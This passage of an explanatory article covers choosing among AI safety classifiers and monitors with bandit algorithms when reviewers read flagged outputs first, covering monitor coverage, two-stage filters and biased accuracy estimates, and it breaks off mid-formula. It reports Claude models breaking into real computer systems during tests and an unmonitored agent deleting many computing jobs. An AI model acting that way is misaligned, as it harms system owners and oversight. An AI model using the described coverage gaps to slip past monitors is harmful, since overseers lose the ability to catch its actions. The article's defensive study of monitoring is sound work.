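# Choosing among AI safety classifiers with bandit algorithms when flagged cases are reviewed first

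## How are AI safety classifiers used, and which outputs do people review?

Companies that run large language models use automated classifiers to look for harmful outputs, such as instructions for a biological weapon or an AI agent's attempt to break into a computer system. A large operator may have several classifiers for the same job and has to decide which one to rely on. One way to decide is with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks an option, observes how well it did, and shifts towards the options that have done well. For safety classifiers, the observations would come from human reviewers, who judge whether outputs are harmful. But reviewers have time for only a tiny part of the traffic, and they usually start with outputs that a classifier has already flagged. Their verdicts therefore don't cover a representative sample of outputs, and an algorithm that learns from them can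 favour the wrong classifier.

No published experiment seems to have tested bandit algorithms for choosing among classifiers of language-model outputs when flagged cases are reviewed first. Most of the relevant evidence comes from the statistics of missing data, content moderation on social media, the evaluation of search engines, and tax audits. How far that evidence applies here depends on how AI companies use their classifiers and reviewers.

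### Detectors and flags

A *detector* is any classifier or monitor that scores an AI output, or a whole transcript of an AI's work, and may flag it as harmful. Detectors differ in what they take as input and in how much computing they need. An input classifier scores the user's request, and an output classifier scores the model's reply. In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published plans for safeguards that included both kinds. Both would run in real time, and the output classifier would update its score at each new token (a word or piece of a word). The company also planned a slower layer of more thorough checks that would not delay the user.

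Running a second language model over all the traffic takes a lot of computing. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the extra computing at about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku screens for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tried two designs that need less because they reuse the main model's work. One is an activation probe, a simple linear formula applied to the model's internal values as it processes text. The other retrains only the model's last layer to sort prompts into harmful and harmless. On test prompts about biological weapons, the best probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, with almost no extra computing. The retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier that adds 25% to the computing.

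Some of the most expensive classifiers to run are general-purpose language models that receive a whole transcript and instructions on what to look for. People in the field often call them monitors. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusual version, in which Claude assesses each of its own conversations right after responding. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also includes a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review.

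The detector flags an output when its score passes a threshold set by the operator. Flagged outputs are either blocked or sent to a person. A lower threshold catches more harmful outputs but also raises more false alarms, so a single number can't describe the detector's accuracy. For example, suppose that 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, and that a detector flags 80 of the harmful outputs and 1% of the harmless ones.

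| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 999 (false positives) | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 98,901 (true negatives) | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all outputs that are truly harmful, here 0.1%. *Recall* is the share of the harmful outputs that the detector flags, here 80%. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are truly harmful, here 80 out of 1,079, or about 7%. Precision is this low because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by about a thousand to one, so flagging even 1% of them produces far more false flags than true ones.

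The same arithmetic explains why human labels are scarce, especially for the harmful outputs that a detector misses. In this example, a reviewer finds a harmful output in about one of every 13 flagged outputs, but in only about one of every 5,000 unflagged outputs picked at random. Real prevalence may well be lower than 0.1%; Cunningham and colleagues assume in their cost calculations that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of production traffic. Reading is also slow, and one agent transcript that Anthropic analysed in September 2026 ran to more than 2,000 actions.

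### From score to verdict

Suppose an AI agent inside a company finishes a coding task and leaves a *trajectory*, the record of all its steps. A chain of earlier events determines whether a person reads that trajectory.

First, a detector has to score an output, and operators score only part of some kinds of traffic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of AI. According to a blog commentary on that document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor scores every reply that involves extended reasoning in common agent software. Another scores 25% of the consequential actions in common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use.

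Next comes a filter. A cheap first detector discards whatever scores below its threshold, and a stronger, more expensive one scores the remainder again. Cunningham and colleagues write the cost of such a pipeline as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + *f* × cost of stage 2,

where *f* is the fraction of harmless inputs that get past the first stage. On their illustrative prices a probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model. If 5% of harmless inputs get past it, and the second stage costs as much as the main model itself, the total comes to 5.1% instead of 100%. In their tests, pipelines of this sort cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. There was even a range in which two stages did slightly better than the strong detector alone, probably because the two made different mistakes and the first stage removed false alarms that the second would have raised. The drawback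 is that the simple version counts everything below the first threshold as harmless, and the stronger detector has no opportunity to correct that.

Outputs that remain after filtering join a queue for human review. Reviewers have limited capacity, so operators use *prioritised review*, in which people examine flagged or high-scoring outputs first. A reviewer reads the trajectory and either escalates it or dismisses it as a false alarm. This verdict is the operator's best evidence of whether the flag was correct, but reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that staff wrongly dismissed some flags on the company's training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. The queue had also grown too long. By spring 2026, every flagged environment needed a human decision, and faults were appearing faster than staff could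 filter or fix them.

An output's *review probability* is the chance that a human examines it, given what the operator knew about it beforehand. It is the product of the chances along the chain:

review probability = P(a detector scores it) × P(it passes the filters, once scored) × P(a reviewer reaches it, once queued).

An output from traffic with 0.2% coverage has at most a one in 500 chance of review, however alarming its content. An output that scores below the threshold has no chance of review unless it reaches a person some other way.

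### What the companies report

Offline monitoring means reviewing what AI agents did after they have done it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have published anything about how they do this with their own agents, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 assessment from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its monitor, a GPT-5.4 Thinking model, covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. People received about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of trajectories, or at most about one per 10,000. At Anthropic, a second-stage filter removes false positives and passes on about 50 trajectories a week, which researchers read by hand, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic's own September assessment confirms the two-stage design, in which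 a Claude Opus 4.8 monitor runs before the filter.

One-off searches also filter cases in stages. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed in a second scan. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

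The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. The same fault had switched off the logging of flags, so Anthropic later ran another classifier over the transcripts it had kept. Apart from those of contractors whose job was to attack the model, it flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. How reassuring this is about the rest of the 133 million exchanges depends on the second classifier's recall, which can't be measured by reading only the transcripts it flagged.

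GovAI has a similar worry about offline monitoring in general, and concludes that outsiders cannot judge its overall effectiveness from what the two companies have made public. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned AI might take. The companies therefore know the right answer without needing a reviewer. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts reach a person, and later filters can discard flagged transcripts. In a hypothetical case where the monitor flagged 90% of the attacks and the filter kept 70% of those, reviewers would see only 63% of the attacks.

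OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported. This measures recall only on the cases that employees noticed, and GovAI points out that it means little if employees catch only the obvious ones. Suppose there are 100 harmful trajectories, 20 of them obvious and 80 subtle. Employees report 10 of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones, and the monitor flags all 20 obvious ones and 20 of the 80 subtle ones. The monitor has then flagged everything that employees reported, but its recall on all 100 is 40%.

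GovAI asks companies to publish the fraction of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the fraction of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. It adds that the results are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, which is hard to check because some real attacks go undetected.

People do find missed cases, but haphazardly. When Anthropic first searched for break-ins, it checked about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. In another case, described in the blog commentary on the risk report, an AI agent working outside the monitored traffic deleted a large number of computing jobs, and people found out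 because the jobs were gone.

### Why an operator has to keep choosing

After the break-ins, Anthropic checked which of its detectors would have caught the first three. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which examines an agent's proposed actions before they run, would have blocked 66% of the model's actions in the first incident and 55% in the second. It would have let the third through, blocking only 7% of actions. The offline monitor would have caught the second and third but probably missed the first, where it flagged around 1% of actions.

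A third candidate, the set of classifiers that blocks cyberattacks in Anthropic's public models, would have stopped all three. But it is not the best choice for cybersecurity tests, where attacking a target is the assigned task. The classifiers flag far too much in those tests, so Anthropic leaves them off.

Anthropic runs several detectors at once. Each one uses computing time, and the same few reviewers handle all the flags, so even an operator that runs every detector it has must decide which detector's flags to review first and which detector is allowed to block.

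Test results give limited help with that decision. The harmful prompts in Cunningham and colleagues' test came from synthetic data and hired attackers, and the harmless ones included many borderline cases, so they expect more false positives in the test than in ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because this comparison measures self-assessment against another classifier, it doesn't count harmful conversations that both miss.

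The best classifier today may not remain the best. Zhang and colleagues expect self-assessment to improve with each new model, since the same model holds the conversation and assesses it. The ranking of detectors could therefore change within months. The options change too: Anthropic added another offline classifier, aimed at incidents like the break-ins, within weeks of disclosing them. An operator that wants to keep its choice up to date needs evidence from live traffic. The obvious source is reviewers' verdicts, which cover about 50 trajectories a week at Anthropic's reported rate.

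## How does a bandit algorithm choose among detectors, and what does it promise?

The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and wants to find the best one without spending too much on the others. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) traces the problem to Thompson, who studied it for clinical trials, and credits Robbins with its modern form. In a trial, every patient who gets the worse drug loses out, so the doctors want to treat patients well while learning which drug is better. An operator that has to learn about several detectors on live traffic is in a similar position.

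### Detectors as arms

The options are called *arms*, and here each arm is a detector. There are *K* detectors and *T* rounds, and every round goes as follows:

1. The algorithm puts one detector in charge of a batch of traffic.
2. The operator observes a reward between 0 and 1 for that detector's work.
3. The algorithm updates its estimate for that detector and leaves the other estimates alone.

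The operator has to define the reward. A sensible one gives much more credit for catching a harmful output than it deducts for a false alarm. The share of correct decisions would be a poor reward, because when 0.1% of outputs are harmful, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. The standard theory assumes that the operator sees the full reward, which would require people to review enough of each batch to judge the detector fairly.

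Write μ(*a*) for the true average reward of detector *a*, and μ* for the average of the best detector. The usual measure of an algorithm's performance is its *regret*, which Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines as

R(*T*) = μ* × *T* − [μ(*a*₁) + μ(*a*₂) + … + μ(*a*_T)],

where *a*_t is the detector in charge in round *t*. Suppose two detectors have averages of 0.8 and 0.6. The difference of 0.2 is the *gap*, written Δ. An algorithm that puts the worse detector in charge in 150 of 1,000 rounds has a regret of 150 × 0.2 = 30. The operator can't compute this number, since it doesn't know the true averages, but mathematicians can prove limits on it.

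An obvious approach is to try every detector for a fixed number of rounds and then keep the one that did best. Slivkins proves that with a well-chosen trial length, regret grows no faster than about *T*^(2/3). But a detector that is plainly bad after ten rounds still gets its full share of the trial. Algorithms that adapt to results as they come in can reduce the rate to about the square root of *T*.

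### UCB1 step by step

The best-known adaptive algorithm is UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound", from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It first tries every detector once. After that, it computes an index for each detector and puts the one with the highest index in charge:

index = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of rounds completed and *n* is the number of those in which this detector was in charge. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for a detector with few rounds behind it and shrinks as the detector gets more.

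Suppose that after ten rounds detector A has been in charge six times, with an average of 0.70, and detector B four times, with an average of 0.60. The next three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Index of A | Index of B | In charge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.70 + 0.88 = 1.58 | 0.60 + 1.07 = 1.67 | B | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.70 + 0.89 = 1.59 | 0.58 + 0.98 = 1.56 | A | 0.7 |
| 13 | 0.70 + 0.84 = 1.54 | 0.58 + 1.00 = 1.58 | B | |

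UCB1 picks B first, although B's average is lower, because B has been tried fewer times and so has a larger bonus. A low reward then reduces B's average and the extra round reduces its bonus, so UCB1 switches to A. It picks B again in round 13. With this little data, the bonuses are larger than the averages, and UCB1 does little more than alternate between the two detectors. The averages determine the choice only after many more rounds.

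### What the guarantee says, and what it needs

Auer and colleagues prove that the expected regret of UCB1 after *T* rounds is at most

8 × Σ (ln *T* / Δ_i) + (1 + π²/3) × Σ Δ_i,

where the sums run over all the detectors that are worse than the best one. The regret grows only with the logarithm of *T*, and Lai and Robbins had already shown that no algorithm can improve on logarithmic growth in the long run. With two detectors and a gap of 0.2, the bound is about 370 after 10,000 rounds and about 550 after a million. Picking a detector at random would cost 1,000 and 100,000.

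Even so, 10,000 rounds would take a lot of human review. At Anthropic's reported rate of 50 trajectories a week, they would take almost four years even if each round needed only one reviewed trajectory. The bound is pessimistic, though. Auer and colleagues prove a constant up to 16 times smaller for a more complicated version of the algorithm. Another variant did substantially better than UCB1 in their simulations, but they could not prove a bound for it.

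The proof works by asking how a worse detector could ever have the highest index. At least one of these must be true:

- The best detector's average is below its true value by at least its bonus.
- The worse detector's average is above its true value by at least its bonus.
- The worse detector's bonus is still more than half the gap.

The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality limits the probability of each of the two estimation errors to *t*⁻⁴, which is tiny after a few dozen rounds. The worse detector's bonus falls to half the gap once UCB1 has picked it 8 ln *T* / Δ² times, and after that UCB1 hardly ever picks it.

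The logarithmic bound gets worse as the gap shrinks, since nearly equal detectors are hard to tell apart. But choosing the worse of two nearly equal detectors adds little regret each time. Slivkins uses this to derive a bound that doesn't depend on the gaps. For any small number ε, detectors with gaps below ε add at most ε*T* to the regret in total, and each of the others adds at most an amount proportional to (ln *T*)/ε. The value of ε that balances the two gives a regret of order √(*KT* log *T*). No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because every algorithm has regret of at least order √(*KT*) on some set of detectors.

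All of this assumes that the next reward the operator observes from a detector has an expected value equal to that detector's true average, whatever its earlier rewards were. The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality requires this condition, and Auer and colleagues point out that their theorem needs nothing stronger. Rewards don't have to be fully independent over time, and two detectors can make the same mistakes. But if prioritised review gives the observed rewards a different average from the true one, more data will narrow the algorithm's confidence interval around the wrong value.

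### Thompson sampling and Exp3

*Thompson sampling* replaces the bonus with random draws. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) describes a version in which each reward is either a success or a failure. For a detector with *S* successes and *F* failures, the algorithm draws a random number from the Beta(*S* + 1, *F* + 1) distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. It then puts the detector with the highest draw in charge. After 8 successes and 2 failures, the curve is wide, so the draws vary a lot and the detector is sometimes chosen even when another has a better record. After 80 successes and 20 failures, the draws stay close to 0.8.

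Agrawal and Goyal prove that the regret of Thompson sampling is logarithmic when the gaps are fixed, with the best possible constant, and of order √(*KT* ln *T*) in the worst case. They also cite experiments on advertising and news recommendation in which Thompson sampling performed better than competing algorithms when results arrived late. That would matter for detectors, since a human verdict may come days after the output.

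Both algorithms assume that each detector's true average stays the same. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) drops this assumption and allows any sequence of rewards, even one an opponent fixed in advance to fool the algorithm. Its algorithm, Exp3, picks detectors at random, giving higher probabilities to those with better records and some minimum probability to every detector. It then divides the reward it observes by the probability of choosing that detector. If a detector had a 20% chance of being chosen and earned 0.6, Exp3 records 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and in rounds when the detector is not chosen it records 0. The expected recorded value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, the reward the detector would have earned if chosen.

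With suitable settings, Exp3's expected regret is at most 2.63 √(*TK* ln *K*), measured against the single detector that would have done best over the whole period. For two detectors, this bound is about 310 after 10,000 rounds, slightly below the UCB1 bound in the earlier example, but about 3,100 after a million, far above it. Dividing by the probability corrects for the algorithm's own choice of detector, but not for the reviewers' choice of which outputs to read.

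### One detector in charge, or all of them running silently

In the setups described so far, the operator learns only about the detector in charge. Slivkins calls this *bandit feedback* and contrasts it with *full feedback*, in which the rewards of all the arms are visible after every round. An operator can get close to full feedback by running every detector on the same traffic, letting one block or escalate, and logging the others' scores. A verdict on an output then shows which detectors were right about it. The operator no longer has to put a possibly bad detector in charge to find out how good it is, and can use an algorithm designed for full feedback, such as Hedge, which Exp3 is based on.

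Silent running adds almost nothing to computing costs for the activation probes that Cunningham and colleagues tested, but each separate classifier like the one in their example adds 25%. Silent running also provides incomplete evidence. When the detector in charge blocks an agent's third action, for example, nobody finds out what the agent would have done next or whether another detector would have caught the agent then. And a silent detector gets credit for a catch only if a person reads the output it flagged, which is unlikely if the review queue contains only what the detector in charge has flagged.

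### Low regret is a different goal from finding the best detector

An operator might care only about which detector to use after the trial, not how well the detectors do during it. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with medicine and cosmetics. In a trial for a severe disease, every patient on the wrong treatment counts, so regret is the right measure. A company testing face creams before a launch only wants to end up with the best cream, so it uses *simple regret*, the gap between the best option and the one it recommends.

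Keeping regret low during the trial conflicts with recommending the best arm at the end. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, with three or more arms and success-or-failure rewards, a smaller upper bound on an algorithm's regret implies a larger lower bound on its simple regret. UCB1 keeps regret low by giving very few rounds to arms that seem worse, so it is slow to detect when one of them is actually the best. Simple regret falls exponentially with the number of rounds if the trial divides them equally among the arms, but only as a power of that number with UCB-type sampling. That result concerns long trials, and UCB-type algorithms sometimes made better recommendations in short or moderate ones.

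Low regret is a reasonable aim when the selected detector is blocking real attacks during learning, because its mistakes then have consequences. Regret hardly matters if all the candidates run for a month without blocking anything before the operator commits to one.

### The averages are biased even when every reward is visible

After running a bandit algorithm, an operator will probably want to know how good each detector is, and the natural estimate is its average reward. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves that for many common algorithms this average is too low in expectation for every arm. This bias can appear in as few as three rounds. Suppose detectors A and B each succeed half the time. The algorithm uses A in the first round, B in the second, and whichever did better in the third, choosing A if they tie.

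| First rewards (A, B) | Round 3 goes to | Expected average of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | A | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | B | 0 |
| 1, 0 | A | 0.75 |
| 1, 1 | A | 0.75 |

All four cases are equally likely, so A's expected average is 0.4375, although its true success rate is 0.5. The expected average is too low because a first success is corrected more often than a first failure. If A starts with a success, it gets another round, which tends to pull its average down towards 0.5. If A starts with a failure and B succeeds, A isn't tried again and its average stays at 0.

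The theorem requires two conditions. First, if the algorithm picks a detector, it would still have picked that detector had its average been higher and everything else the same. Second, when the algorithm passes over a detector, that detector's results don't affect which of the others it picks. Nie and colleagues show that UCB-type algorithms, Thompson sampling and the greedy rule, which always picks the detector with the highest average so far, meet both conditions. In their simulations with two normally distributed arms whose means were 0.25 apart, the greedy rule still had a bias of about −0.2 after 1,000 rounds. Algorithms that keep exploring had much less bias in long runs, and under a UCB-type algorithm the bias for the best arm soon went to zero.

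They also tried several corrections for the bias. Taking a second sample each round and using only the second samples for estimation removes the bias but wastes half the data. Dividing each observation by the probability of the choice that produced it, as Exp3 does, also removes the bias, but in their tests it made the mean squared error about 2.4 to 4 times as large.

The theorem applies when the operator fixes the detector and the stopping time in advance. But an operator is likely to stop when one detector looks clearly better and then report that detector's average. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that stopping this way and choosing the detector this way both push the estimate upwards. They call the title of the earlier paper "unfortunately misleading for practitioners". For example, if an operator alternates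 between A and B and stops at A's first success, a true success rate of 0.5 for A gives an expected average of about 0.69, because half the time A succeeds on its first case and the trial ends with an average of 1.

Shin and colleagues also give a formula that explains both directions. For any one detector,

bias = −Cov(average reward, number of rounds) / E[number of rounds].

If a high average tends to go with more rounds, as it does when the algorithm favours detectors that are doing well, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. If a high average ends the trial early, it goes with fewer rounds, and the bias is positive. Reporting the winner adds upward bias, since the top detector has usually had some luck. When these effects combine, the overall bias can be positive or negative. For lil'UCB, an algorithm that looks for the best arm, Shin and colleagues prove that the average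 of the arm it reports is too high in expectation, although it can still fall below the true value in a single run. Their companion paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019), also derives limits on the size of such errors.

### Why confidence bounds already allow for this bias

UCB1's guarantee holds even though its averages are biased, because the proof requires only that each average stay within its bonus of the true value.

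Slivkins explains this with a *reward tape*, an imagined list of random rewards written out for each detector before the first round. Each time the algorithm puts a detector in charge, it reads the next entry on that detector's tape. The algorithm's choices determine how far along each tape it reads, but not what is on the tape. For any fixed number of entries *n*, their average is an unbiased estimate of the detector's true mean reward, and the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality limits how far off it is likely to be. With a bonus of √(2 ln *T* / *n*), the chance of an error larger than the bonus is at most 2/*T*⁴. Adding up these chances for every length and every detector gives at most 2/*T*², or two in a million for 1,000 rounds. The bounds therefore almost certainly hold at every length at once, including whatever length the algorithm reaches.

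The bonus also leads the algorithm to retry a detector that had unlucky results. While that detector goes unused, *t* keeps growing and *n* doesn't, so its index slowly rises until the algorithm chooses it again. The greedy rule has no bonus, which is why its bias could persist for 1,000 rounds.

The tape argument works only if the operator can read every entry the algorithm reaches. With prioritised review, some entries stay blank, and which ones depends on what the detector flagged. The bonus accounts for the number of entries the algorithm has read, but not for a pattern in the blanks.

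## What can be learned about a detector from its reviewed flags alone?

The simplest pattern of blanks arises when reviewers read every flag and nothing else, which leaves a blank wherever no detector raised a flag. In practice, reviewers may not have time to read every flag, but we assume for now that they do and that they make no mistakes.

Take an imaginary operator with 100,000 outputs a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Two detectors, A and B, run on all the traffic:

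| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged | 600 | 800 |
| False alarms | 198 | 990 |
| Precision | 75% | 45% |
| Harmful outputs missed | 400 | 200 |
| Recall | 60% | 80% |

Both detectors catch 500 of the same harmful outputs, so reviewers find 900 different ones in total. The operator can't fill in the last two rows because nobody reads the 100 harmful outputs that both detectors miss.

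The operator knows each detector's precision exactly, because precision depends only on flagged outputs. Recall also depends on the total number of harmful outputs, and the operator knows only that there are at least 900. A's recall is therefore at most 600/900, or 67%, and B's is at most 89%. Neither recall has a useful lower limit, because thousands of the roughly 98,000 unread outputs could be harmful.

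### Why the unknown total cancels

Precision favours A by a wide margin, but precision ignores misses. Suppose that a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. If *H* is the unknown number of harmful outputs, a detector's total cost is

cost = (cost of a false alarm × false positives) + (cost of a miss × (*H* − true positives)).

The operator can't calculate this without *H*. But a detector that flags nothing would cost 10 × *H*, and subtracting that amount leaves

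relative cost = (cost of a false alarm × false positives) − (cost of a miss × true positives).

Reviewers' verdicts supply everything in this formula. It gives 198 − 6,000 = −5,802 for A and 990 − 8,000 = −7,010 for B, so B's cost is lower by 1,208 a day. The full costs, 4,198 for A and 2,990 for B, differ by the same amount. If there had been 5,000 harmful outputs instead of 1,000 and each detector had flagged the same ones as before, both full costs would have been 40,000 higher and the difference would not have changed.

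This follows from algebra, so it holds whether or not the detectors make similar mistakes and however hard the missed cases are. It also holds when some misses do more harm than others, as long as reviewers grade the severity of each caught case.

Recalls can be compared in the same way. A's recall is 600/*H* and B's is 800/*H*, so A's is 0.75 times B's whatever *H* is. Epidemiologists use this ratio when only people who screen positive have a biopsy or another definitive test. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* (Chock, Irwig and colleagues, 1997) considers two tests given to the same people, with a definitive test for anyone positive on either. Such a study can't estimate either test's recall, but it can estimate without bias the ratio of their recalls and the ratio of their false-positive rates.

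When one test catches more cases but raises more false alarms, Chock and colleagues measure the trade-off as extra false alarms per extra case caught. B raises 792 more false alarms than A and catches 200 more cases, or about four extra false alarms per extra case. B is therefore the better choice if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

Chock and colleagues point out that this ratio depends on prevalence. If only 100 of the 100,000 outputs were harmful and both detectors kept their recall and false-positive rates, B would raise about 40 extra false alarms per extra catch. A would then be the better choice under the same weights of 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. So the detector that does better on an operator's customer traffic may not be the better choice for its internal agents.

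The relative cost also gives a bandit algorithm a reward that the operator can observe: 10 points for each confirmed catch, −1 for each false alarm and 0 for each unflagged output. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) uses a similar reward for decisions such as lending, where a rejected application earns 0 and the bank finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Wei notes that the true cost of a rejection is unknowable, but that it could be set to zero if it were known to be the same for everyone. The cost of leaving an output unflagged does vary, since it is 10 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. But the total cost of flagging nothing is the same for every detector compared on the same traffic, so leaving it out doesn't affect the comparison.

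### When reviewers read only one detector's flags

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version of the cancellation in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*. They compare an existing decision policy, such as a doctor's choice of which patients to test, with a proposed new one. The outcome is visible only for patients the doctor tested. Patients whom neither policy would test drop out of the comparison of overall costs, but the outcomes of those whom only the new policy would test remain uncertain.

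The same problem arises if A is the active detector, B runs silently, and reviewers read only A's flags. If the two detectors share 90 false alarms, B flags 1,200 outputs that A doesn't, and nobody knows how many of these are harmful. B costs 2,092 a day more than A if none are harmful and 11,108 a day less if all are. B costs less than A if at least 191 of them are harmful, and in the example 300 are.

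This range is too wide to settle the choice. An operator that worked out a range of possible costs for each detector and then compared the two ranges would get a result about 150 times as wide. Both ranges include the uncertainty about the 98,002 outputs that neither detector flagged, so it would be counted twice. Guerdan and colleagues show that taking the difference in cost before working out the range avoids this. The order doesn't matter for precision, which doesn't depend on the unflagged outputs.

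### Detectors tried on different days

The cancellation requires both detectors to face the same number of harmful outputs, which may not happen when a bandit algorithm assigns each batch to one detector. Suppose A runs on a day with 1,500 harmful outputs and B on a day with 1,000. With the same recall as before, A catches 900 and B catches 800. A then looks better by 1,793 in relative cost, although B would have had the lower cost on either day. Randomly dividing each day's traffic between the detectors would, on average, remove this difference in harmful outputs.

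Randomisation can fail if cases then drop out, as seems to have happened in a cervical cancer screening trial called IMPROVE. The researchers randomly assigned 16,410 women either to take their own sample for a virus test or to have their general practitioner take it. In the self-sampling group 93.0% returned a sample, against 76.6% in the other group. Follow-up tests found serious disease in 0.96% of the women screened in the self-sampling group and 0.72% of those screened in the other, a ratio of 1.33. This ratio may not mean that self-sampling catches a third more disease, because the dropouts may have left the two groups of screened women with different risks.

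But van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, suspect that the women who dropped out of the practitioner group were at higher risk than those who stayed. If so, the two groups differed in prevalence as well as in the test they took. Women who tested positive on one test also took the other. Of 72 women whose disease was found through self-sampling, 69 were also positive on the practitioner's sample, and of 41 whose disease was found through the practitioner's sample, 39 were also positive on their self-collected sample. The ratio of self-sampling's recall to the practitioner test's is then (39/41) / (69/72) = 0.993, so the two methods are about equally good at finding disease.

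The correction uses two ways of writing the chance that both tests catch a case. It equals A's recall times the share of A's catches that B also flags, and it equals B's recall times the share of B's catches that A also flags. Therefore

recall of A / recall of B = share of B's catches that A flags / share of A's catches that B flags.

In the running example the shares are 500/800 and 500/600, and their ratio is again 0.75. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula, so the two sets of catches can come from different days, as long as each detector's recall and the overlap between them stay the same. The operator runs each day's idle detector on that day's confirmed catches, 1,700 in total, rather than on all 200,000 outputs. It can then estimate that B would have caught 900 / 0.75 = 1,200 harmful outputs on A's day. Van de Ven and colleagues derive a similar estimator for false positives, which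 allows a comparison of the two costs.

### Scores that mislead

The cancellation doesn't help with some common scores, even when both detectors see identical traffic. If reviewers read only a detector's own flags, the share of its decisions that they confirm is its precision. A detector that flagged ten outputs a day, all harmful, would have a perfect score but could still miss 99% of the harmful outputs. A bandit algorithm rewarded with this share would choose A over B and cost the operator 1,208 a day.

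Another popular measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. In *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, Cook (2016) simulated classifiers that select their own test cases. Half of the cases were truly positive, and only the highest-scoring half of all cases went into the test. A good classifier had an AUC of 0.830 on random cases but 0.719 on the cases it had selected, because they covered only a narrow range of its scores.

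In the same simulations, an equally good classifier whose scores were uncorrelated with the first one's had an AUC of 0.936 on the cases the first one chose. An operator would see a large gap between two classifiers of equal quality, with the one that chose the cases scoring lower. When the two classifiers' scores were correlated, though, Cook found that the AUC of the one that hadn't chosen the cases could also be too low.

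*Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* describes a similar error in medicine. In a common trial design, everyone takes both screening tests, but only people with a suspicious result or symptoms get the invasive test that settles the diagnosis. The rest get a less sensitive check. This can distort one screening test's AUC more than the other's, so researchers may recommend the wrong test.

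### Verification bias and selective labels

An operator may also need to know the recall of a single detector, for instance because its safety policy requires a recall of at least 70%. In the running example, reviewed flags show that A fails, since its recall can't exceed 67%, but they can't show whether B passes. Regulation can raise the same difficulty. The EU's AI Act requires appropriate accuracy from high-risk systems, and Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy calculated only from observed outcomes may misrepresent a system's actual performance.

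In medicine, the error in such estimates is called *verification bias*. It arises when the chance that doctors check whether a person is ill depends on the test result. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. The test is positive for 80 of the ill people and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors verify all 170 positives but only 83 of the 830 negatives, and find 2 ill people among those 83. Recall among the verified people is 80/82, or 98%, but the test's true recall is 80%. Precision is 47% either way.

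Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. In terms of detectors, it is

recall = *p* × flagged / (*p* × flagged + *q* × unflagged),

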